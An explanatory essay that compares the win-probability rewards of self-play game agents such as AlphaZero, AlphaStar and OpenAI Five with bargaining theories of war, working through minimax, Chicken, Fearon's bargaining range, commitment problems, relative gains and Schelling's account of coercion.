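# Win Probability and Bargaining in War: What Game-Playing Agents Are Trained to Want

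## What self-play agents are trained to maximise

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as Go, chess or StarCraft. Many of the strongest learn by self-play, which means they play against current or past copies of themselves and adjust their play according to the results. Developers decide what counts as a good result, and in competitive games they usually choose winning. The agent therefore learns to raise its win probability, which is its chance of winning the game. This measure does not include the margin of victory or the losses the agent took to win.

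Researchers often have more than games in mind. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present a superhuman agent for Stratego, which they describe as "a board wargame resembling military chess". They list military conflict among the real-world settings in which people make decisions without knowing what the other side knows.

Bargaining theories of war, by contrast, start with two sides that disagree over something they could in principle settle, such as a border or a policy. Because fighting kills people and destroys wealth on both sides, there is usually a settlement that both would have preferred to war, and these theories try to explain why they failed to reach it. One explanation is that each side knows its own strength and resolve (the losses it will accept for what is at stake) better than the other side does, and has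 reasons to exaggerate them. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. On this view, force is a way of bargaining. It inflicts losses and conveys resolve, which changes the terms on which both sides are willing to stop. A side may not need outright victory, or may not find it worth the losses.

Whether a program that plays to win can represent any of this depends on what its builders reward.

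### Reward, policy and equilibrium

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of the game's state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that total normally includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 1, a win counts the same whether it comes in a minute or an hour.

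In game theory, a best response is a policy that gets the highest payoff against a particular opponent. Two players' policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Most other games are mixed-motive, or "general-sum" in the technical literature. In these games, the players' interests conflict only in part, so some outcomes are better for both players than others.

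In zero-sum self-play, one network plays both sides, so its reward averaged over the two sides is zero however good it gets. *GameSmith* (2026), on language models that learn from two-player games, therefore defines the objective for one side at a time and treats the opponent's moves as part of the environment. The network improves because it is trained to gain reward for each side at the other's expense, and no play can increase the two sides' combined reward.

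### The rewards of four landmark systems

AlphaGo Zero, which the company DeepMind built in 2017, learned Go from random play with no human games to copy. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop. A neural network takes in the board position and puts out two things: a probability p for each move, and a value v that estimates how likely the player to move is to win. A tree search uses the network to look ahead and produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays out the game with those and scores the final board. It then labels every position z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 if not. Training changes the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

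(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The term with π and p brings the network's initial move probabilities closer to those produced by the search, and c‖θ‖² penalises large parameters.

AlphaGo Zero computes the score in points at the end of every game of Go, but its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. If P is the chance of winning, the expected reward is P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1, which rises exactly when P rises. Maximising reward is therefore the same as maximising win probability. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

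Chess games can end in a draw, so the successor system, AlphaZero, scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the program therefore maximises the expected outcome, P(win) − P(loss), rather than the probability of winning. A certain draw is worth 0, the same as a coin flip between winning and losing. A draw is the closest thing to a settlement in these games, but its value is fixed halfway between a win and a loss, so the players cannot negotiate its terms or make it worth more to both of them.

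AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, used the same three numbers. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues applied no discount, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". They added other training signals because StarCraft is too big to explore by chance. An agent that builds its first air units clumsily loses more games, so it tends to give up on air units before it learns to use them. Training therefore began with imitating human replays. Later training penalised the agent for drifting away from human-like play and sometimes gave it a small extra reward for following a build order from a human game. These additions favour human-like play, but none of them rewards sparing units or losing less badly. The finished agent ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

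OpenAI Five, the exception among these agents, played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions, and a single reward at the end gives very little information about which decisions mattered. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state their goal as maximising the probability of beating professional players, but in practice they maximised a shaped reward, which also rewards intermediate steps. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold.

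A barracks starts out worth more than winning the game, but the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. At 40 minutes the factor is 0.6⁴, about 0.13, so a barracks is worth 0.78 points while the win is still worth 5.

Most importantly here, the team then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, which makes all ten rewards add up to zero. Suppose that in a quiet early stretch every hero on both teams collects 500 gold, worth 3 points per hero before the time factor. After the subtraction everyone gets 0, so heroes get no reward when both teams gain equally. If one team's heroes collect only 300 gold each, worth 1.8 points, they get −1.2 and their opponents get +1.2. Berner and colleagues justify the subtraction by saying that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team must hurt the other. This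 is true of the final result, but applying it to gold was the designers' choice. The choice was sensible because gold in Dota is only a means to winning.

By OpenAI's own account, OpenAI Five maximised a discounted sum of future rewards, most of them proxies for winning, rather than win probability itself. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues rewarded the agent only for the result. It learned much more slowly, but it still reached 155 on their skill scale, where a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. The proxy rewards therefore seem to have served mainly to speed up learning.

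These examples are old by the field's standards, but the win/loss reward is still used. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) examined how little machinery an agent needs for a strategy game of armies, territory and fog of war. Their agent gets +1 for capturing the enemy general, −1 for losing its own, and 0 if the game runs to 2,048 turns. It gets no reward for land or troops. A random player almost never finds the enemy general, so they started the two generals a few cells apart and widened the gap as the agent improved. The trained agent came first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

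Other recent work also rewards winning, which is still the default choice, at least for two-player competitive games. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives board-game agents +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game, with no earlier rewards and no discount. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches AlphaGo Zero's ±1 reward. For Stratego, Sokota and colleagues describe self-play as shifting probability towards decisions that lead to wins, and they count a draw as half a win when measuring success. By that measure, their agent scored 85% against the game's most decorated player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. *SPIRAL* (2025) applied the approach to language models, training them by self-play on zero-sum language games, and found that the reasoning skills carried over to other tasks.

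### The minimax theorem in a small game

The default has a good mathematical justification. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value that each side can secure.

To state it, let A be a table of payoffs to one player, with a row for each of that player's options and a column for each of the opponent's. A mixed strategy chooses among the options at random, with fixed probabilities. Write x for the row player's probabilities and y for the opponent's, so that the row player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. Then

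max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

On the left, the row player fixes a mixed strategy first and the opponent gives the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent has to go first. The theorem shows that replying second gives no advantage when both players may randomise. The row player can guarantee at least v, the minimax value, and the opponent can guarantee conceding no more than that.

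In this invented example, an attacker can cross a mountain pass or a river ford, and the defender can guard only one. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning; the defender wins otherwise.

| | Defender guards the pass | Defender guards the ford |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack over the pass** | 20% | 80% |
| **Attack at the ford** | 60% | 20% |

If the attacker always uses the pass, a defender who works this out guards the pass and holds the attacker's chance of winning to 20%. The same is true of the ford. If the attacker instead chooses the pass 40% of the time and the ford 60% of the time, it wins 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 44% of the time against a guard on the pass, and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the time against a guard on the ford. Randomising therefore raises the win probability the attacker can guarantee from 20% to 44%.

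Similarly, if the defender guards the pass 60% of the time, the attacker's chance of winning is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44% over the pass and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% at the ford. So the value of the game to the attacker is a 44% chance of winning. On the ±1 scale that agents train on, that is 2 × 0.44 − 1 = −0.12 for the attacker and +0.12 for the defender.

The attacker's 40/60 mix wins 44% of the time whatever the defender chooses, so the attacker doesn't need to know how skilled the defender is or what the defender wants. But the mix gives up some easy gains. Against a defender who always guards the pass, attacking at the ford every time would win 60%, while the mix still wins only 44%.

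The two sides never both prefer one outcome to another, because their payoffs add up to zero. Any truce worth more than −0.12 to the attacker is worth less than +0.12 to the defender, who would do better to fight. The bargaining range, meaning the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, is therefore empty even without hatred or mistrust.

Announcing a strategy doesn't help either. Suppose the attacker publishes the 40/60 mix and is bound to stick to it. The defender's best reply still leaves the attacker on 44%, so the announcement costs nothing, and by the theorem no other announcement could do better. (Announcing the actual move is another matter. An attacker who truthfully names the pass drops to 20%.)

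The same logic removes any reason to inform the opponent truthfully. Adding a round of messages before the battle leaves the attacker's average at 44%, because the defender can hold the attacker to that figure by ignoring the messages and the attacker can secure it by sending noise. Any message that helped the defender choose better would hurt the attacker by the same amount, so a defender who understands this has no reason to believe anything the attacker volunteers.

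### Chicken, where both sides can lose

People often use the game of Chicken as a simple model of a crisis. Each of two sides chooses to back down or stand firm. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Back down | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Back down** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Stand firm** | +1, −1 | −5, −5 |

In Chicken, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero in three of the four cells. The game would be zero-sum if the fourth cell, the clash, paid 0 to each side. Instead the clash is terrible for both, and that one outcome makes Chicken very different from a zero-sum game.

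The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side stands firm and the other backs down. In the third, both randomise and stand firm 20% of the time. Each side then averages −0.2 whichever option it picks, because standing firm gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) and backing down gives 0.2 × (−1). They clash 4% of the time.

In Chicken, a player can guarantee −1 by always backing down, but this guarantee is no longer a guide to how to play. In the attack game, each side's equilibrium payoff was the same as the payoff it could guarantee, whereas in Chicken it can be +1, −1 or −0.2, depending on the equilibrium. If both players back down, each would have done better by standing firm, so mutual caution isn't stable.

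Some outcomes are now better for both sides. If both back down, each gets 0, which is better than −0.2 or −5. A public coin toss to decide who backs down would also give each side 0 on average. Both sides would follow the result without enforcement, because the loser of the toss prefers −1 to −5 and the winner prefers +1 to 0.

Binding announcements, which were worthless in the attack game, also become valuable here. If one side publicly commits to standing firm 25% of the time, slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium, the opponent expects −0.5 from standing firm and −0.25 from backing down, so it backs down. The committed side then averages +0.25 instead of −0.2. If it can commit to standing firm every time, it gets +1.

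Telling the truth can also help both sides. Suppose one side cannot back down because it has sent orders that it can no longer recall. If the opponent believes this, it gives way, and the payoffs are +1 and −1 instead of −5 each. But a side that could still back down has an incentive to make the same claim. Mixed-motive games give each side reason both to inform its opponent and to deceive it, which is a large part of why crises are hard to read.

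### Why the guarantee makes self-play strong, and where it stops

The minimax theorem explains why self-play gets so far without a human teacher. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that in two-player zero-sum games, principled self-play methods converge to a minimax equilibrium, and that in a balanced game a player at that equilibrium will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. In principle, enough computing power solves any finite game of this kind. If the agent has a habit that an opponent could exploit, the copy it plays against is rewarded for finding and exploiting it, and training then removes the habit. A policy with no such habits left is also safe against unfamiliar opponents, including human champions whose games it has never seen.

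Naive self-play can go round in circles. In the attack game, an attacker who favours the pass teaches the defender to guard it. The attacker then learns to use the ford, the defender moves the guard there, and the attacker goes back to the pass. Vinyals and colleagues saw this problem in StarCraft. One remedy is fictitious self-play, where the agent trains against an even mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium. AlphaStar used a more elaborate version, with a league of past and present agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Straka and colleagues trained their agent against its current copy alone, with a bonus that keeps play from becoming predictable too early.

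Real agents only approximate the equilibrium. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games when OpenAI opened it to the public, but 29 teams beat it.

The argument depends on the game being zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one side is safe against any equilibrium strategy for the other, so it doesn't matter if two agents trained separately. In Chicken, two agents trained separately could each learn an equilibrium in which they are the side that stands firm. Each strategy would work in its own equilibrium, but if the two agents met, each would get −5. Bakhtin and colleagues argue more generally that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power, because there may be many workable conventions and humans use only a few of them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*,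 goes further and considers Nash equilibrium itself an inadequate target for learning in general-sum problems.

Even when a game is zero-sum as specified, the guarantee covers only the specified payoff. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example loses extra lives when it storms a guarded pass, and the reward leaves out this loss, worth 0.5 on the ±1 scale. The trained agent correctly solves the game it was given, so it still chooses the pass 40% of the time. Its reward is still −0.12, and nothing in training would reveal a problem. With the lives counted, though, this mix guarantees only −0.32, because the defender may guard the pass. Choosing the pass 32% of the time would have guaranteed about −0.22.

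That is an easy case, since the missing cost only shifts the best mix of attacks. If fighting is also costly for the defender, the true payoffs no longer add up to zero, and there may be settlements that both sides would prefer to the battle. An agent with a ±1 reward cannot value those settlements. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems where people can build a fast, accurate simulator. For a war, building an accurate simulator of movement and combat would be a smaller part of the job than deciding what each ending is worth to each side.

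## The cost of fighting and the range of acceptable settlements

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars moved from explaining war mainly by what the winner hoped to gain to explaining it as a failure of bargaining. In the older view, states seek victory, which is close to the objective of a self-play agent. The newer view owes most to a short model by the political scientist James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

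### Deriving the range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them, such as a territory. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. The expected value of war is then

for A: p − a

for B: (1 − p) − b

A accepts any share of at least p − a. B accepts as long as its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p − b, which means that B will let A have up to p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever

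p − a < x < p + b

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever fighting is costly, whatever each side's chance of winning.

If p = 0.7, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B. These add up to only 0.7 because the war would destroy the other 0.3. Any settlement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.9 is better for both sides than war. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War* that both sides always do better than they would by fighting if each gets a share equal to its chance of winning. Here A would get 0.7 instead of 0.6, and B would get 0.3 instead of 0.1.

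Both sides prefer any settlement inside the range to war, but within it one side's gain is the other's loss, and where they settle depends on how they bargain. In Fearon's simplest version, A imposes a new division and B either accepts it or fights. If A knows B's costs, it takes 0.9 and B accepts. If B could impose the division instead, A would get 0.6.

The costs a and b are measured relative to the stakes. If B cares little about the territory, b is large even when few of its soldiers would die. A low cost in the model therefore corresponds to high resolve. Costs also affect the terms of a deal without changing either side's chance of winning. If b rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the most that A can demand rises from 0.9 to 0.95, even though A's win probability is still 0.7.

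Fearon relies on three assumptions. There is a true value of p, even if the sides have different estimates of it. Neither side likes risk for its own sake, so each would take half of the prize for certain over a coin flip for all of it. And the prize is divisible.

### What a win-only reward does to the range

Now suppose that A and B are agents that care only about winning. Their costs of fighting, a and b, are zero, so A accepts a share of 0.7 or more and B lets A have at most 0.7. The range of acceptable settlements shrinks to the single point p = 0.7, where both sides are indifferent between settling and fighting.

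That calculation overstates the room for agreement because it assumes the agents value shares of the prize. AlphaZero's reward covers only wins, draws and losses. On its ±1 scale, war at p = 0.7 is worth 0.4 to A and −0.4 to B. If a settlement counts as a draw, worth 0, A accepts it only when p is at most 0.5 and B accepts it only when p is at least 0.5, so they agree only when the odds are exactly even. The reward is 0 whatever the terms, so at p = 0.7 A maximizes its expected reward by refusing a settlement that would give it 90% of the territory, and B maximizes its own by accepting one that would give away all of its territory.

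This objective has three defects, and they are easy to run together:

- The agent has no action for settling, such as proposing a division.
- The reward has no value for partial outcomes, so 90% of the territory and 10% of it look the same.
- The reward has no cost of fighting, so the agent gains nothing by ending a war early.

Fixing one of these does not fix the others. The table uses the same numbers as before.

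| What the agents can do and what they value | Settlements that both accept at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Win-only reward, no way to settle | None on offer |
| Can settle; a settlement counts as a draw; fighting is free | None (p would have to be exactly 0.5) |
| Can settle; a settlement counts as a draw; fighting is costly | None (p would have to be between 0.3 and 0.6) |
| Can settle; shares have value; fighting is free | A gets exactly 0.7, which is no better than war for either side |
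| Can settle; shares have value; fighting is costly | A gets anything from 0.6 to 0.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to designers, because a casualty penalty is the obvious addition to a win/loss reward. A draw is worth half the prize, but A expects 0.6 from war even after subtracting the cost of fighting, so it refuses a draw. A casualty penalty would therefore make peace possible between nearly equal opponents, but a much stronger side would still fight. If the agents cannot settle, the penalty can only change how they fight, as in the mountain pass example.

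### Private information and reasons to misrepresent it

The model seems to prove too much, since states do fight. Fearon's main explanations are private information and commitment problems.

Suppose A knows that p = 0.7 but is unsure of B's cost of fighting, which is 0.2 with probability 70% and 0.05 with probability 30%. If A demands 0.75, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.2, and otherwise they fight and A expects 0.6. The larger demand is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, which is better than a certain 0.75, so A rationally accepts a 30% risk of war. If war comes, it is wasteful because both sides would have preferred any split that gave A between 0.6 and 0.75.

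If A asked B whether it would fight, and demanded less whenever B claimed to be resolute, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that, in this type of bargaining, statements that have no consequences of their own leave the risk of war unchanged so long as A does not randomise its demands. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." To be believed, a state has to do something that a less resolute state would not, and such acts can make war more likely.

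The two sides may also disagree about p. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.35, A wants at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.55. No split satisfies both, even though at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

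In Fearon's account, states rarely publish their war plans because military engagements themselves have a strongly zero-sum aspect. Self-play handles this part of war well. It is sensible for an agent to hide its plans so that it can win a battle, but the same secrecy can prevent a deal that would have made the battle unnecessary.

Baliga and Sjöström show that whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what the sides don't know about each other. If they are unsure only about each other's costs, a share of 0.7 for A is acceptable whatever those costs are, so an impartial mediator could guarantee peace by proposing it. War occurs in the example because A prefers to gamble on 0.9. If the sides are unsure about each other's strength, there may be no split that every possible opponent would accept. Strong states must then get more, which gives weak ones a reason to pose as strong. Only a risk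 of war deters them, so no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in that case.

### Commitment problems

Private information is a poor explanation for some wars. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its opponent requires always prefers conceding it to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that Britain did the opposite before the Second World War. Britain made concessions in the mid-1930s, when it was very unsure of Hitler's aims, and went to war in 1939, after it had become more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information, because after five years the fighters usually know each other well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least that long.

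Powell's alternative is that both sides can see a deal they would prefer to war, but one of them would later break it. Suppose that war destroys 20% of the prize and that A, a rising power, would win with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from next year on. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize a year. Once A is stronger, it can get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves B at most 0.44 a year. A patient B therefore does better to attack now, even if A offers it everything this year.

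Yet both sides would prefer an equal split in every year to war today, since it would give B 0.5 instead of 0.48 and A 0.5 instead of 0.32. But B knows that A would demand 0.56 as soon as it could. In general, if war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the sides are patient enough, they fight when A's win probability is due to rise by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here. Fearon, who worked out an earlier version of this argument, notes that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

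A first-strike advantage has a similar effect. In the original example, suppose A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.6 if B does. A then needs at least 0.7 to refrain from attacking, and B will let it have at most 0.8, so the range of acceptable settlements shrinks by two-thirds. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, no split would be stable. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then.

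Sometimes the disputed territory would make whoever holds it stronger in a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell extends, the weaker side keeps conceding and no war occurs if each slice of territory shifts the odds of winning only slightly. Fighting becomes better than conceding only when a single loss, such as that of a decisive mountain pass, would shift the odds sharply.

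Peace may also be expensive to maintain, because states pay for the armies that deter others from overturning a settlement. The basic model leaves out this cost. Suppose that war would destroy 0.3 of the prize and end the need for those armies, while decades of deterrence would use up 0.35. Peace then leaves 0.65 to share, less than the 0.7 left after war, so no peaceful split is better than war for both sides. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war", or into some form of dictatorship.

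When no deal would hold, fighting may be the best choice, and a win-only agent would fight. It would also fight when a deal would hold, because its reward does not depend on whether a deal would hold.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon's third explanation, which he finds less convincing, is that some prizes do not allow compromise. A dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, set off the Franco-Prussian war. But states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, and they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

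Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A would win a war over a throne with probability 0.7, losses from fighting might reduce the war's expected value to 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. A peaceful lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would prefer it to war. But the loser of the lottery would have nothing and could still fight, with an expected value of 0.6 for A or 0.1 for B. The loser would therefore have a reason to ignore the result, unlike the loser of a coin toss in the game of Chicken, who accepts the result because a clash would be worse.

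Even this solution may fail in some disputes. Baliga and Sjöström cite work on sacred places, where each side will accept only complete victory, and note that pride or ideology can rule out settling by coin toss. A win/loss reward makes every dispute like this because the players cannot share a victory, so even a divisible territory becomes as hard to bargain over as a throne.

### Relative gains

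Realists, who see international politics as a contest for power and security, object that states care about doing better than their rivals rather than about doing well. If they are right, a war that hurts both sides may still be worthwhile for the side it hurts less. War might then be close to zero-sum, which would make the win objective much easier to defend.

Joseph Grieco, a prominent defender of the realist position, wrote a state's utility in 1988 as

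U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is the other side's, and k is how much it minds the gap between them. With this utility for both sides in Fearon's model, the width of the bargaining range falls from a + b to

(a + b) / (1 + 2k)

With k = 0, the range is still 0.6 to 0.9. With k = 1, it is 0.7 to 0.8, and with k = 10 it is about 0.014 wide. So concern for relative gains makes peace harder, but the range disappears only in the limit, where the sides care only about the gap.

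OpenAI chose that limit for OpenAI Five by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's. Applied to the dispute between A and B, the subtraction leaves a single acceptable split, 0.75, because B's losses from war would be 0.1 greater than A's and the difference counts as a gain for A. The rewards would include both sides' losses in full, but avoiding those losses would bring the two agents no joint benefit. A penalty for losses therefore does not create a range of acceptable settlements if the designer then makes the total zero-sum.

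Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, but argues that the relative-gains hypothesis has very different implications than usually presumed. The effect depends heavily on the number of states. A war that costs A 0.1 and B 0.2 improves A's position against B but weakens both against every state that stayed out. If A has several rivals, concern for its relative position can be a reason to settle.

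The reason a state cares about the gap also matters. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) links this concern to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier work had mostly explained it through different assumptions about their preferences. A rival's gain is dangerous if the rival can later turn it into military advantage, but much less so if fighting would be ruinous. On this reading, relative gains belong with the commitment problems above. The right k would vary between disputes, and a reward that fixes it at the extreme would be wrong for most of them.

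A simpler version of the objection is that any division of a good is relative, because more for one side is less for the other, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) observes. This is true of every split within the range, but it doesn't make war zero-sum, because the 0.3 that fighting destroys goes to neither side.

### Three or more parties

Fearon's result applies to two sides. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that with three sides the range can be empty even if nobody has secrets and all promises are binding.

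In one of Gallop's examples, three equally strong states disagree about a policy that can take any value from 0 to 1. Their preferred values are 0, 0.5 and 1, and each loses utility in proportion to its distance from the outcome. The winner of a war sets the policy. If the state at 0 attacks the middle state, the policy will end up on average 0.25 away from what it wants, and it loses another 0.125 from fighting. It therefore rejects any compromise above 0.375. If the state at 1 attacks the state at 0, it expects an average distance of 0.5 and loses another 0.1 from fighting, so it rejects anything below 0.4. No policy is acceptable to both. The two states are comparing a compromise with different wars, whereas if there were only two states, both would compare it with the same war.

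A third party can also keep the peace. In this example, the state at 1 would join a war between the other two, which makes attacking the middle state less attractive to the state at 0. The state at 0 will now accept any policy up to 0.625, so policies between 0.4 and 0.625 are stable.

It is hard to say how often the range is empty. Gallop simulated 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences and found war in 75,051 of them, about 1%, but that share depends on which combinations are included. In historical data, about 15% of militarised disputes with more than two states became wars, compared with 2% of those between two. Some of that difference may arise because disputes draw in more states as they escalate. The result applies to policies that affect everyone, but when three states are dividing a good such as territory, Gallop's model still has a division they all prefer to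 war.

So the claim that a better deal always exists is too strong. But this does little to justify the win objective. For the state at 0, a victory by the middle state leaves the policy half as far away as a victory by the state at 1, yet a win-only reward would count both as the same defeat.

### Leaders, factions and mistakes

The model treats each state as a single, rational decision-maker, and critics have disputed both assumptions. Jonathan Kirshner argued in 2000 that experts with the same facts often make different forecasts, so two governments can disagree about who would win even if neither has private information. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), David Lake tested the theory against the 2003 Iraq War and called for more attention to how leaders misread information. Lake and Wan still regard doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to the theory.

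Fearon had already conceded part of this. By his strict definition of rationality, people who draw different conclusions from the same facts are only boundedly rational, and he thought this might be a more important source of disagreement about strength than secret information. He argued that if secrets were the main source, leaders who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should conclude that they were less likely to win, but he knew of no clear case in which they had. He still defended studying fully rational states, on the grounds that we need to know what they would do before we can say how much of a war to blame on error.

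The model can accommodate the objection that states are not single actors. Baliga and Sjöström note in their review of work on domestic politics that a leader who takes much of the gain from a war and suffers little of the loss is biased towards fighting. In Powell's version, the ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. Suppose war destroys 20% of the prize and A wins with probability 0.7. The faction in power keeps 90% of whatever A gets, and the faction out of power gets 10%. A's rulers have a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory.

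The rulers then value a settlement at half of A's share, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. After a victory, they can expect 82% of what the war leaves. Allowing for the risk of defeat, fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.46 to them, so they will reject any settlement that gives A less than about 0.92, but B will concede at most 0.76. Any share above 0.56 would have been better than war for A as a whole.

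Some settlements are acceptable to both countries, but none is acceptable to both A's rulers and B. The other faction could in principle bribe the rulers to make peace, but it can't credibly promise to keep paying once it has taken power. The objection therefore changes whose costs and benefits belong in the model, but the designer of a simulated state still faces the same choice. An agent that represents A's population should settle for 0.6, while one that represents A's rulers should refuse.

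## Coercion: using harm to change an opponent's choice

In Fearon's model, A can demand more territory when war becomes more costly for B, even if A's chance of winning stays the same. The ability to hurt an opponent therefore has value apart from the ability to defeat it. The economist Thomas Schelling started from this observation in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most later work on coercion builds on it.

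### Brute force and coercion

Brute force means taking or holding something by overcoming the opponent's strength. It doesn't depend on what the opponent wants, so it works on floods and weeds as well as on armies. Coercion means using threatened or limited harm to make an opponent choose to comply, so it works only on someone who has something to lose and is able to do what the coercer wants. A police officer can knock a suspect out by brute force, but would then have to drag the suspect to jail. If the officer instead uses a painful hold and loosens it as long as the suspect keeps walking, the suspect will choose to walk there.

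The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. The German attack at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if the aim was to use up French infantry, but coercion if the aim was to make the deaths of so many young men unbearable, so that France would give up. Whether an act is coercive can also depend on whose decision is being considered. Schelling points out that the bombs that fell on London in 1940 might have frightened Londoners into leaving, but for Churchill they slowed transport and production. This made the war harder to fight but didn't give him a reason to stop.

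Win probability describes brute force well, because only one side can overcome the other. But both sides can hurt each other badly at the same time, and one side's pain does not reduce the other's.

The two cases also differ in what counts as success. Prison succeeds at keeping criminals off the streets by locking many of them up, but it succeeds at deterring crime when there are few people to lock up. Similarly, a designer who rewards an agent for the damage it does would be rewarding it for threats that failed.

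Sometimes winning is only a step towards coercion. The Greek writer Xenophon described a Persian commander who drove off the local fighters and then burned their villages, so that the people hiding in the hills would come down and submit. In 1847 the United States captured Mexico City and traded it back for what it wanted from the war. Nuclear weapons removed the need for this step, since a country can now devastate an enemy it has not defeated. Schelling concludes that a nation mostly wants its armed forces for the influence that comes from being able to hurt, and that "victory" is an inadequate description of this aim.

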